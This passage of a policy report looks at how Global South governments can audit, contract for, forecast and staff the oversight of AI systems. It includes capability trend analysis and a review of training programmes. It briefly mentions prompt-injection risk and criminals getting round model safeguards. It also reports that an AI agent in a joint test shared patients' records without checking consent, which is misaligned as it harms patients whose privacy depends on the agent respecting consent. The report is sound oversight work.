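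An assessment can be useful without being a full audit. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas did thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with GIZ, Germany's development agency. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the recommendations included balancing men and women better in the training data and removing farmers' identities before any public release. Such changes cost little early in a system's development. An advice service for farmers in Kenya and India had invested heavily in checking its answers, but it had no structured defence against malicious instructions hidden in text and no plan for AI incidents. The teams cooperated willingly, but those that made the changes received no certificate and no advantage in winning public contracts.

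### Is the shortage one of money or of skill?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare because nobody requires or funds them, and that skilled people will appear once someone does. They point out that Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion but allocates less than 0.5% of it, or under about $21 million, to oversight. They also say their own audits were small and cheap, though they give no prices.

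Dias gives more weight to capacity in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 brief for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. She interviewed 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia, and found shortages of time, computing power, money and skills. Training is expensive, trained people often emigrate, and certification bodies lack the staff to take on AI. Adapting one bias test for India meant rewriting its questions, having people check them, translating them into seven languages, checking the translations and devising new measures.

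The disagreement arises partly because testing many models and auditing one system are different kinds of work. Dias cites a test of 30 models that cost $38,001 in fees for closed models and took about 19,500 hours of accelerator time for open ones. At $4 an hour, the computing would cost another $78,000. Few audits of a single system need nearly as much money or computing. The statistical part of the Robot Laura audit used 2,874 records and an existing toolkit, so a laptop could presumably handle it. The scarce resource for an audit is people who know what to ask and have time to find the answers. In the hypothetical welfare trial, for example, visiting 400 rejected households at two hours each would take 800 hours, or a little over five of the small unit's 60 person-months a year.

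Dias also agrees with part of the funding argument. She identifies regulation as a main driver of this work and finds that market incentives have been too weak. One of her interviewees said the Global South companies that have their AI checked mostly have international clients, who must meet foreign rules such as the European Union's AI Act. But the two papers are not fully independent, as Dias thanks Galdon Clavell and a colleague from Eticas for contributing to her brief.

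The audits by Eticas are good evidence that an experienced foreign organisation can work in these countries when somebody pays, but weaker evidence that funding would produce local auditors. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that securities laws in the 1930s created the modern financial audit industry in the United States, so demand can build a profession, but a ministry that needs an audit this year can't wait for that to happen. It could cheaply test whether local auditors are available by inviting bids for a single audit in which local staff do at least half the work. If no suitable team can bid, money alone won't be enough to get local audits done.

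Even a team with money and skill needs access to the system it is auditing. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that matches people's records across government databases, but could not get access and published its method and human rights findings instead. Auditors can sometimes learn something without access. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires used the published method of a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina, to reconstruct how it worked, and found contamination in its training data. But outsiders can rarely find out what happened to the people a system scored, because the government holds those records.

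### Contracts, loans, laws and records

A government has the most power over a vendor before it signs the contract. For the welfare system, a contract could include these terms:

- The ministry and an auditor of its choice may test the system and see its training records, scores and logs.
- The vendor must give notice before it changes the model, the data or the alert threshold.
- The ministry will publish the audit's findings, with personal data and security details removed.
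- The ministry may suspend the system at any time without a penalty, and may keep its data in a usable form.

In November 2026 Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, demanded the right to switch off AI systems, saying her government must be able to tell a seller to stop as a condition of purchase, according to the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung. *Global AI Policy and Regulation* (Videgaray, 2024) had advised Barbados to develop a purchasing framework that weighs the costs, risks and benefits of AI tools. These sources, and the papers by Dias and by Galdon Clavell and Magaard, contain no example of a Global South contract in force that gives the buyer the right both to test an AI system and to switch it off.

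The closest example is in Bermuda, which is much richer than most of the countries considered here. On 4 December 2026, its government announced a policy for its own use of AI. Systems that review individual cases will be subject to bias assessments and audit requirements, and departments must keep unapproved autonomous features switched off. The government will release money for AI projects in its 2026/27 budget only when the projects meet the safeguards, according to bbc.bm's *Government seeks public input on AI policy*. The rules take effect in phases over six months, so it is too early to judge whether departments follow them.

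A right to switch off an AI system is only useful if the ministry can manage without it. If the ministry has dismissed the caseworkers who used to assess households, suspending the software would also suspend payments. The ministry needs a manual procedure and staff who have practised it. This also helps if someone else turns the system off. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos and Fable, the company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones and had to disable both models for everyone.

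Lenders have similar power, because development banks and donors pay for many of these systems. They could require a published independent audit and include its cost in the loan. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder that makes independent evaluation a binding condition, and they note that the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, which sets safeguards for its projects, doesn't mention AI. In 2020, during the pandemic, Eticas screened AI systems proposed for Inter-American Development Bank funding, and the bank later adopted the screening as a standing internal tool. This is a weaker measure than an audit, because screening a proposal can't show how a system will affect people after it launches. A borrowing government can ask for audit money in its next loan without waiting for its lender to change policy.

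The law can require checks on AI systems that buyers and lenders would prefer not to examine. Brazil's AI bill would require risk and impact assessments and let regulators accredit auditors, but it was still a proposal when Dias wrote. Neither paper identifies a general duty to audit AI that is in force in the Global South. Existing law can still lead to an examination, as it did in Buenos Aires, where two civil society organisations brought a constitutional challenge and the court declared the facial recognition system unconstitutional. However, lawsuits deal with one system at a time, usually after the harm has occurred.

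A duty to audit also needs enforcement. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered had published one, according to research that Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite. Data protection rules can also make audits harder. Dias reports that an AI research organisation in Kenya had to use expensive technical methods to comply with such rules while testing AI safety. A government that creates a duty to audit should specify which personal data auditors may see, and under what protections.

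A ministry can start keeping its own incident record without waiting for a vendor, lender or parliament. Each entry should give the date, the system's version, its input and output, what the official did and what happened to the person affected. The ministry also needs to record the total number of decisions, because a system with fewer reported failures may still be the worse one. Ten failures in 1,000 decisions is a rate of 1 percent, while forty in 20,000 is a rate of 0.2 percent.

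Neither paper describes a Global South government that keeps such a register. In Chile, GobLab, a university laboratory, maintains a public list of state algorithms. This is a useful starting point because a ministry has to know which systems it has before it can record their failures.

Good records also make reassuring findings easier to trust. Joseph (2026), in *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*, reported that financial regulators in Barbados had found no measurable evidence of a systemic risk from AI but wanted closer monitoring of its use. The strength of that finding depends on what banks record and report. Even a careful register will miss some harm, because families won't complain about alerts they should have received but didn't. To find such cases, staff have to check by hand a random sample of people the system did not flag.

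## How can a country follow where AI is heading?

Audits and incident registers cover the systems a government already has, but its next budget, training plan or three-year contract will have to suit models that don't exist yet. Nobody can predict those models reliably. A small team can still follow the published evidence, work out how different rates of progress would affect the country, and notice early when one of those assumed rates looks wrong.

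### A year's work for a small team

This could take the unit of five analysts about 110 working days a year, or 5.5 of its 60 person-months. The split below is illustrative.

| Task | What the team does | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Record a few public measures each month, with their dates, versions and margins of error | 24 |
| Write scenarios | Twice a year, describe two or three situations the country could face in three years, including who can use the best models and at what price | 20 |
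| Ask for probabilities | Put 20 questions to about 20 people, such as bank security officers, call-centre managers, nurses and researchers | 20 |
| Translate | Estimate what each scenario would do to jobs, revenue and security | 40 |
| Score | Compare last year's probabilities with what happened | 6 |

Each question needs a date and a clear way to settle it. For example, "Will the five largest call-centre companies employ fewer people in December 2028 than they do today?" is better than "Will AI transform call centres?", which is too vague to score. The experts should answer alone, read one another's reasons and then answer again, so that the most senior person does not decide the result.

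The answers are commonly scored with the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who said 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. One year of scores is weak evidence of skill, because even if someone correctly gives a 70 percent chance to each of 20 unrelated events, anywhere from 10 to 18 of them could easily happen.

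Forecasts without probabilities are harder to score. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described how he expected AI to develop until 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls his forecast almost entirely right but lists three misses: American limits on chip exports to China came in late 2022, not mid-2024 as he expected, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not appear. The post's author later worked with Kokotajlo, so he is not a neutral judge. A reader who cares about the general direction would rate the forecast highly, but one who had to budget by its dates might not.

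Institutions in the Global South have done parts of this work. Barbados's regulators reached a reassuring finding about AI and the financial system, which gives the country a baseline. It would be more useful if they also named the measurement that would change their minds. Abungu and colleagues list four ways Global South countries could influence advanced AI. The list is a good start for scenarios, since a team could attach a dated question to each way. Segun and colleagues proposed a yearly African report on risks and incidents, which could publish these questions and their scores.

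### What the time horizon measures

The best-known public measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, calculates from more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. In simplified form:

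chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50 percent horizon)^b)

The number b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 with a 50 percent horizon of roughly 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80 percent horizon at about 4 hours. Both figures fit a curve with b = 1. On that curve, the model would succeed at about 94 percent of one-hour tasks, but would reach 99 percent only on tasks shorter than ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is only an illustration, since METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more short tasks. A 99 percent horizon still matters to a health ministry, which could hardly accept a chatbot that gives safe advice only half the time.

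The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work alone. A model with an eight-hour horizon also can't do everything a professional does in a day. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can check, and the people it pays to do them start without background, like new employees. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A ministry therefore needs to find out which of its own tasks a model always fails, because trying those again won't help.

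### From 16 hours to next year

Starting from 16 hours, the two ends of the UN panel's range of doubling times give very different results:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 128 hours | 1,024 hours | 8,192 hours |
| Seven months | 52 hours | 172 hours | 565 hours |

After one year, the faster rate gives a little over three 40-hour weeks of work, and the slower rate gives a little over one. By the end of a three-year contract, the faster rate gives about four years of full-time work, and the slower rate gives about 14 weeks.

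Even the starting point is uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because the best models fail too few of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the 16-hour starting point were uncertain by the same proportions, the true value could be anywhere from about 7 to 88 hours. After a year, it could be anywhere from about 22 hours (low start, slow growth) to about 700 hours (high start, fast growth).

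For short plans, uncertainty about the starting point matters more than uncertainty about the growth rate. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom. Projections using the two doubling times differ by that factor only after almost three years.

The growth rate also depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). At that rate, 16 hours would grow to about 275 hours in a year. METR corrected an error in its calculations in March, so both figures are best read as rough. Longer tasks would help with the measurement problem, but they take time to build. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated", and by mid-August METR had not added a model to its chart since Mythos Preview.

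### An index made from many tests

A team can compare the time horizon with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so the index can keep rising after models have mastered some of the tests. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

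By late November 2026 the best score was 173. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, the model ranked second of 151 when OpenAI released it in December 2025, but less than a year later it scored 155 and ranked 44th of 242, tied with eight others. A government that had signed a three-year contract for GPT-5.2 at release would still have had about two years left on it.

The index and the time horizon show AI improving at roughly the same speed. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. A rise of fourteen points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings, or about one every 4.3 months. This is weak confirmation, because the rule comes from the same models that METR tested.

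A model's score on any such index can change even when the model hasn't. Epoch listed GPT-5.2 at 153 in early September and 155 in late November, presumably because it had added or revised test results. Within about a week in September, two new versions of a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis cut GPT-6 Astra from 61 points to 53 and Claude Fable 5.1 from 66 to 53, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. A minister who looked only at the totals might have concluded that both models had got worse. The team should save the whole table each time and compare models only within the same version.

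A single score also doesn't show how well a model handles Hausa, nursing or tax law. The team could fill part of this gap by collecting 100 typical tasks from local call centres, clinics and ministries, in the languages people use there, and testing the leading models on them twice a year. The result would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large change.

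### What happens inside the laboratories

Naam, a critic of fast forecasts, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI, he estimates that the real horizon at 80 percent success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from the index and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools, which works against his argument.

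This is good evidence that a government should not read "16 hours" as two days of an employee's work. It is weaker evidence of how long the country has to prepare. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, performance on real work would trail the benchmark by 20 months at the faster rate and about three years at the slower one. Naam thinks the gap is growing, based on OpenAI's data from June to October 2026. If he is right, the delay will be longer, but his data cover only five months at one company.

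Other evidence from inside a laboratory points the other way. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, measured on the company's version of the index (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

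The estimate included unreleased Anthropic models, which governments can't see in public rankings. It also surprised some specialists. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

METR's finding deserves attention but is hard to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers. Globaia notes that the finding is a subjective estimate about one laboratory. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. A team could record the result as a reason to review its plans more often and wait for similar findings at a second company before changing its central scenario.

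### Fast and slow forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, published the best-known fast forecast, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In this scenario, AI that writes software begins to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives by early 2028. Isshiki (一色) reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that in December 2025 the project moved its typical dates to May 2031 for a system that develops software almost by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence. Naam writes that the project's leaders have since published updates in which they again expect a fairly early takeoff.

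Isshiki attributes the later dates to a new model that accounts for electricity shortages, delays in building data centres and limits on chip supply. If Naam is right about real work, even those dates may be too early. A team could therefore add its own slow forecast, in which AI can't do most office work reliably before the 2040s. That date is a planning assumption, not a published estimate.

Forecasts can also differ because they predict different things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) often means AI that could replace people in most thinking work. But Henry Papadatos, who heads the French nonprofit SaferAI, said the term means less now that systems are already quite general, according to Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*. Two experts might both expect AI to automate most programming by 2031 but not to become a good judge or negotiator until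 2045. They could still give dates for AGI that were 14 years apart if they defined AGI differently, so the team should ask about specific tasks instead.

It should also record any conditions attached to a forecast. Suppose an expert sees an 80 percent chance that AGI will arrive this century and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that it will arrive by 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then only 40 percent.

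Some of the disagreement is about how society will respond to AI rather than about AI itself. According to Dnes.bg, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said that people were beginning to realise how much real-world inertia would delay complete social change. That inertia affects some risks more than others. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around a new model, but a criminal can start using it the day it is released. A government could reasonably plan for employment to change slowly and cyberattacks to change quickly.

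### Jobs and revenue

Outsourced office work is a sensible place to start in countries such as Kenya and Ghana. Suppose 100,000 people in a hypothetical country do this work, earn an average of $6,000 a year and pay 20 percent of it in tax, for a total of $120 million a year. In a slow scenario, AI removes 5 percent of the jobs in three years, and the country loses 5,000 jobs and $6 million a year in tax. In a fast scenario, AI removes 30 percent, and the country loses 30,000 jobs and $36 million a year. Lower company tax revenue and reduced spending by workers would add to the losses in both scenarios. The percentages are assumptions, and the team should replace them as it collects figures on local orders, wages and hiring.

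Wages affect when AI becomes cheaper than human workers. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which an AI agent gets better results for the money than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain, which cost about $2,500 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. The six AI models tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. At $15 an hour, the same human work would cost about $240, so AI would have to be far cheaper to compete.

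Low wages may therefore give outsourcing companies more time than American studies suggest, but AI prices can change quickly. TRT Haber reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 points in September, but Astra cost $3.26 per test task and Fable cost $7.63. The team should track the price of completing the local task set with AI as well as the success rate.

A fall in revenue would be especially hard on governments with large debts. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, warns that these governments have limited room in their budgets for expensive AI industrial policies and often measure the full budget effects of such policies poorly. He sees more promise in helping businesses use existing AI productively. If that works, some of the gains could offset the lost jobs, so the team should estimate those gains too.

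### How much warning before an attack tool spreads?

For cyber defence, the useful number is how long after a closed model first appears a downloadable model with similar skills is released. In May, Epoch AI estimated this gap at about four months. In April, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the American lead over China, whose companies often publish their models' parameters, at about seven months.

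A team can check such estimates against the index. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3. The first closed model to score higher, GPT-5.4 Pro, came out on 5 March, a little over four months earlier. Given the margin of error, Kimi K3's score could be between 154.7 and 159.7, so the lag could be about three to seven months.

In November 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox in tests. If the general lag of four to seven months also applies to hacking, a comparable downloadable model could appear between March and June 2027. An agency that started replacing an old system in November and needed six months would finish in May, two months after the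 earliest of those dates and one month before the latest. Criminals could act sooner by getting round a closed model's safeguards, as they did in Mexico.

A government can't foresee everything from trends. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, three American government bodies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break) in December 2026, after advances in breaking encryption. The details were not yet clear. A government that already had a list of the encryption in each of its systems could start planning the same week, without first having to find out what it used.

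### Planning without choosing a forecast

Several decisions make sense whether the fast or the slow forecast is right:

- Keep a current list of systems connected to the internet and the encryption they use, and install urgent fixes within days.
- Review AI contracts every six months, with a right to leave.
- Collect quarterly figures on orders, wages and jobs in outsourced services.
- Run the local task set on new models twice a year.

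Other decisions depend on the speed of progress. A ten-year tax break for a new call-centre park could be a good investment under the slow forecast and a waste under the fast one. Closing a nursing school because AI will soon do the work would be reckless under the slow forecast. Instead of picking a side, the government can agree in advance which signals would change its plans. The thresholds here are only examples:

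| Signal | Decision |
|---|---|
| A downloadable model matches the hacking skills of a closed model that its developer had restricted | Begin emergency patching and disconnect systems that agencies can't fix |
| A model completes 80 percent of the local call-centre tasks for less than local companies charge | Open a retraining fund and stop new tax breaks for routine work |
| Orders at outsourcing companies fall by 10 percent for two quarters in a row | Lower the revenue forecast |
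| Independent testers find faster AI research at a second company | Review all plans every three months |
| Models make no progress on the local tasks for 18 months | Postpone spending that only the fast forecast justifies |

Someone must be responsible for each signal and have the authority to act on it. The team should also record false alarms, because ministers will soon stop paying attention to a threshold that triggers an alarm every month.

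### Foreign measures and slow budgets

Even a careful team will depend heavily on a few foreign organisations. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported that METR had about 30 staff. METR takes no money from the major AI companies, but they give it free computing credits. The AI Futures Project works one floor above it in the same building. Neither fact makes their work wrong, but their opinions may be less independent than a government consulting both thinks. Asking local bankers, nurses and employers for their own probability estimates reduces this dependence, though they may know less about frontier models.

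The measures also leave out much of what matters in the Global South. A model that improves at METR's tasks may not improve at all in Quechua. The team can detect this with the local task set, but it will need a few years of results before it can identify a trend.

Budgets may be the hardest problem. In 2025, the International AI Safety Report's lead writers decided that a yearly report was too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explained that the horizon in one study had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August of that year. A ministry that requests money in early 2027 may not spend the last of it until the end of 2028. In that time, the horizon would double about six times at the faster rate and more than three times at the slower one.

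A finance ministry can shorten the delay by putting a small reserve in the budget and specifying which signals would allow the government to spend it. Parliament would still approve the amount and purpose in advance, and the auditor could check later that the signal had occurred. Without a reserve, the team might see a dangerous model coming four months ahead but have to wait a year for the money to prepare.

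## Who will do the work, and how can they be trained and kept?

Once parliament has approved a budget reserve, the government needs people who know how to spend it. To test the nurses' chatbot, for example, the health ministry needs an official who can question the vendor, an evaluator who can run the test, clinicians who can grade the answers, and nurses who write Hausa as their colleagues do. Hardly anyone can do all of these jobs, so a ministry that advertises for one "AI expert" will probably leave some of the work undone.

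The training times in this table are rough estimates, for people who already know their own profession or language.

| Role | What they must learn | Time needed | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official who questions technical claims | Model versions, samples, margins of error, false alerts, contract terms | One week of teaching, then three months part-time | Review real vendor reports with an experienced colleague |
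| Evaluator with a degree in computing or statistics | Running models, designing tests, bringing out what a model can do, reading logs | Six to twelve months full-time | Repeat a published test and get the same result, then take part in a joint test |
| Specialist in cybersecurity, health or labour | How models fail, how to sample cases, how to write a grading rule | Two to four weeks | Write 50 cases and defend them to an evaluator |
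| Speaker of a local language | The grading rule and its borderline cases | Two or three days | Grade 50 answers twice, a week apart, and compare grades with a colleague |

Officials don't need to know how to program, but when a vendor reports that its child-welfare system scored 0.94, they need to ask how many of the alerts would be right. A trainer could give officials a case like this on the first and last days of a course, and the change in their answers would be better evidence of learning than a satisfaction survey.

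Evaluators take longest to train because much of their skill is noticing when a result is wrong. For example, a model may fail a hacking task only because the tester set up its tools badly. Beginners need someone to catch such mistakes, so a country's first evaluator is the hardest to train at home.

Specialists have already done the expensive part of their training. A nurse who has referred patients for ten years already knows the medicine but needs to learn about sampling. The ministry can hire speakers of the relevant languages by the hour, but it still has to train them, because even native speakers in the Korean part of the joint test sometimes changed their minds about the same answer.

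### What existing programmes teach

Several programmes already train people a government might hire, but most teach policy or machine learning rather than how to test a model for a ministry.

The ILINA Program in Kenya concentrates on frontier risks. It is led by Cecil Abungu, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on how Global South countries could influence advanced AI. Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* sets out 12 weekly classes. Two introduce computing and machine learning, seven cover subjects such as catastrophic risk, company safety policies and legal liability, and three cover social science research. One class covers audits and evaluations, but the practical demonstrations are in the two introductory classes, so a graduate should be able to discuss an evaluation intelligently but would still need practice to run one. The examples come mostly from the United States and the European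 Union.

Some ILINA participants go on to a research fellowship. ILINA's suggested topics for its fifth round include turning evaluation results into policy advice for African countries, which is close to what a ministry needs. The previous year's topics included how to make Global South governments more concerned about existential risk (ILINA, 2025). That is a legitimate aim for a campaign, but a ministry should not leave its choice of priorities entirely to people who trained with that aim.

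A fellowship in Cape Town on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together and with people, offers more technical practice. One fellow built a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can judge when to share private information, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. A health ministry could use someone with that skill, especially since an agent in the joint test shared patients' records without checking for consent.

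The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, whose staff led the work on the African agenda for AI safety, teaches human rights, ethics and the economics of AI with three South African universities. Its new hub with the University of Cape Town plans hands-on training in AI safety and security. The Deep Learning Indaba, an annual African machine learning gathering, uses tutorials, workshops and mentoring to teach how models work.

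Other programmes are designed for officials. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy* describes a pilot by the nonprofit AI Safety Asia for junior researchers and government staff in Southeast Asia, starting in the Philippines and Indonesia. Strathmore University in Nairobi had trained two groups of policymakers and regulators by January 2026, according to CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Fellowship Wrap up Ceremony* (2026). The London School of Economics ran a programme in Latin America in March 2026 that included workshops at the Mexican Senate. LSE's *AI governance programmes* describes lectures and discussions in which participants looked for shared problems and solutions. These can help officials find colleagues to call in other countries, but they don't teach officials how to test a model.

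| Programme | Length | Published numbers or costs |
|---|---|---|
| ILINA | 12-week seminar, then a fellowship for some | $12,000 stipend per junior fellow |
| Cooperative AI fellowship, Cape Town | Research fellowship | About $20,500 per fellow, including accommodation and research managers |
| AI Safety Asia | 12-week pilot fellowship | More than 2,000 professionals "engaged" through all its work |
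| Global Center on AI Governance | One week, five weeks or ten lectures | Over 150 people trained; over 1,000 registered for a free online course |
| Deep Learning Indaba | Six days, plus mentoring and online tutorials | 988 attended in person in 2025; 390 travel grants |
| LSE in Latin America | Lectures and workshops | Mexican legislators and officials, and Colombian experts, at the first workshops |

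The costs come from two Manifund fundraising pages, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* and *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. The two figures are not directly comparable because ILINA's covers only the stipend, while the stipend for the Cape Town fellowship is about $9,400, or 46 percent of the cost.

Many courses for officials are much shorter. IPOS International's *MFA x JSPP21 2025* (2025) describes five days of training in Singapore for 21 senior officials from Asia and Oceania. APCICT's *AI Essentials for Policymakers and Civil Servants* describes a three-day course, partly on writing prompts, that a UN centre offered at the request of the Philippine Senate. Officials can learn which questions to ask in a few days, but that is too little time to practise asking them about a real contract.

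### When vendors do the teaching

In April 2026, more than 180 Philippine officials from 64 agencies attended a workshop on using AI, with sessions led by global technology firms, according to the Daily Tribune's *Gov’t pushes practical AI adoption training* (2026). In Indonesia, a project listed on the website of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, trains officials to regulate AI, with Google Indonesia as a partner. The Global Center's economics course also began as a fully funded programme with Google.

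AI companies know their products well and can often train officials for free. But officials who have learned about AI only from these companies may never have practised questioning their claims. A government could let a company explain how its product works, then have someone independent teach officials to check the company's safety report.

Even a rich government can put most of its effort into adopting AI. Singapore plans to train more than 150,000 public officers by 2028, with compulsory yearly lessons on cybersecurity, data protection and AI, according to The Straits Times' *More than 150,000 public officers to receive AI, data training*. It wants all officers to use AI effectively. A poorer government can start assessing AI risks with far fewer people if they get much deeper training.

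### What the programmes have achieved

Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report* (2026) acknowledges that nobody had systematically gathered evidence on the event's longer-term effects, such as those on careers and leadership. Survey respondents gave the Indaba 4.5 out of 5 for helping to shape their ideas about future study or careers. That is encouraging, but the score measures what attendees thought after the event rather than what they did later.

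Other results are firmer. Reviewers accepted 19 of about 95 research papers without knowing who wrote them. Several lasting groups began as Indaba workshops, including Masakhane, which works on African languages, and SisonkeBiotik, which works on health. A ministry looking for a Hausa speaker who understands language models could start with groups like these.

The Indaba now plans to survey participants immediately after the conference, six months later and a year later. It will also need a comparison group, because people ambitious enough to apply may well have had AI careers without attending. In 2025, 2,974 people applied. The organisers could compare the later careers of some who narrowly missed a place with those of people who narrowly got one.

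For the other programmes, most of the evidence comes from the organisers. AI Safety Asia (2026) says it has "engaged" more than 2,000 professionals in 16 Asian countries, but that could include both 12-week fellows and people who attended one panel. Okolo and Raji praise its training of civil servants, but Okolo's praise is not fully independent because she co-wrote *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo 2025), a report by the Brookings Institution and AI Safety Asia. The Global Center's online course had 1,000 sign-ups, but many people who register for free courses never finish them.

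ILINA (2024) lists some of its alumni's next steps, including a research fellowship at the British research centre GovAI and a training programme in animal advocacy. These are real career steps, but readers can't calculate a success rate without the number of alumni. ILINA can also reasonably count it as a success when a graduate joins a leading research centre abroad, though a Kenyan ministry that hoped to hire her might see it as a loss.

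Results from a single group can't show much about how well a small programme works. If 2 of 12 fellows take government jobs, the rate is 17 percent, but the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 48 percent. Before paying for places, a ministry should ask how many people have completed the programme, how well they did on a practical test before and after, and where they were working two years later.

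### Why trained people are scarce

Okolo and Raji trace the shortage to primary school. They cite an estimate that 70 percent of children in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text by age ten. At university, many students lack advanced computing, up-to-date courses and specialist teachers.

Weak schooling limits how many AI workers a country can produce, but it is less of an obstacle to finding a dozen of them. The Indaba had three applicants for every place, and the Global Center planned its online course for 200 people but admitted more than 1,000 because of demand. Some applicants may not be qualified, and the largest groups at the Indaba came from Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda, so a small island state might have much more trouble finding people. In larger countries, the main shortage is probably of supervised practice and jobs rather than of interested people.

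Computing is the easiest of the university problems to solve on this scale, because students can practise on small models or rent a large machine for a week. Finding teachers is harder. Language is also a barrier, because many leading AI degrees are in the United States and Britain and many courses are in English. This would exclude some of the people the health ministry most needs, such as a nurse who speaks excellent Hausa but little English. The ministry can include them by writing the grading rule and training the graders in Hausa.

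Visas and travel costs keep some people away from training abroad. The Cape Town fellowship's fundraising page mentions researchers who face restrictive visa requirements. Regional programmes may mean fewer difficult visa applications, but they don't make flights cheaper. The Indaba's 390 travel grants were enough for about four in ten in-person attendees.

Public pay scales usually reward rank and years of service, so a skilled 27-year-old evaluator may earn the same as any other junior officer. Okolo and Raji note that technology companies in richer countries offer higher salaries and better resources. Remote work makes it even harder for ministries to compete, because an evaluator can take a job with a foreign employer without moving.

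### What does the 42 percent figure measure?

Okolo and Raji also cite an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI research "migrates abroad", by which they presumably mean researchers. They credit it to MacroPolo, an American think tank, and date it to 2023.

Okolo and Raji use the figure in a passage about the AI workforce worldwide, including in Britain, Germany, France and Canada, so it isn't the share of Global South researchers who emigrate. A German researcher in California might count in the same way as a Kenyan in London. The estimate is good evidence that leading researchers move often, but a minister in Nairobi or Lima can't use it to predict how many local graduates will leave.

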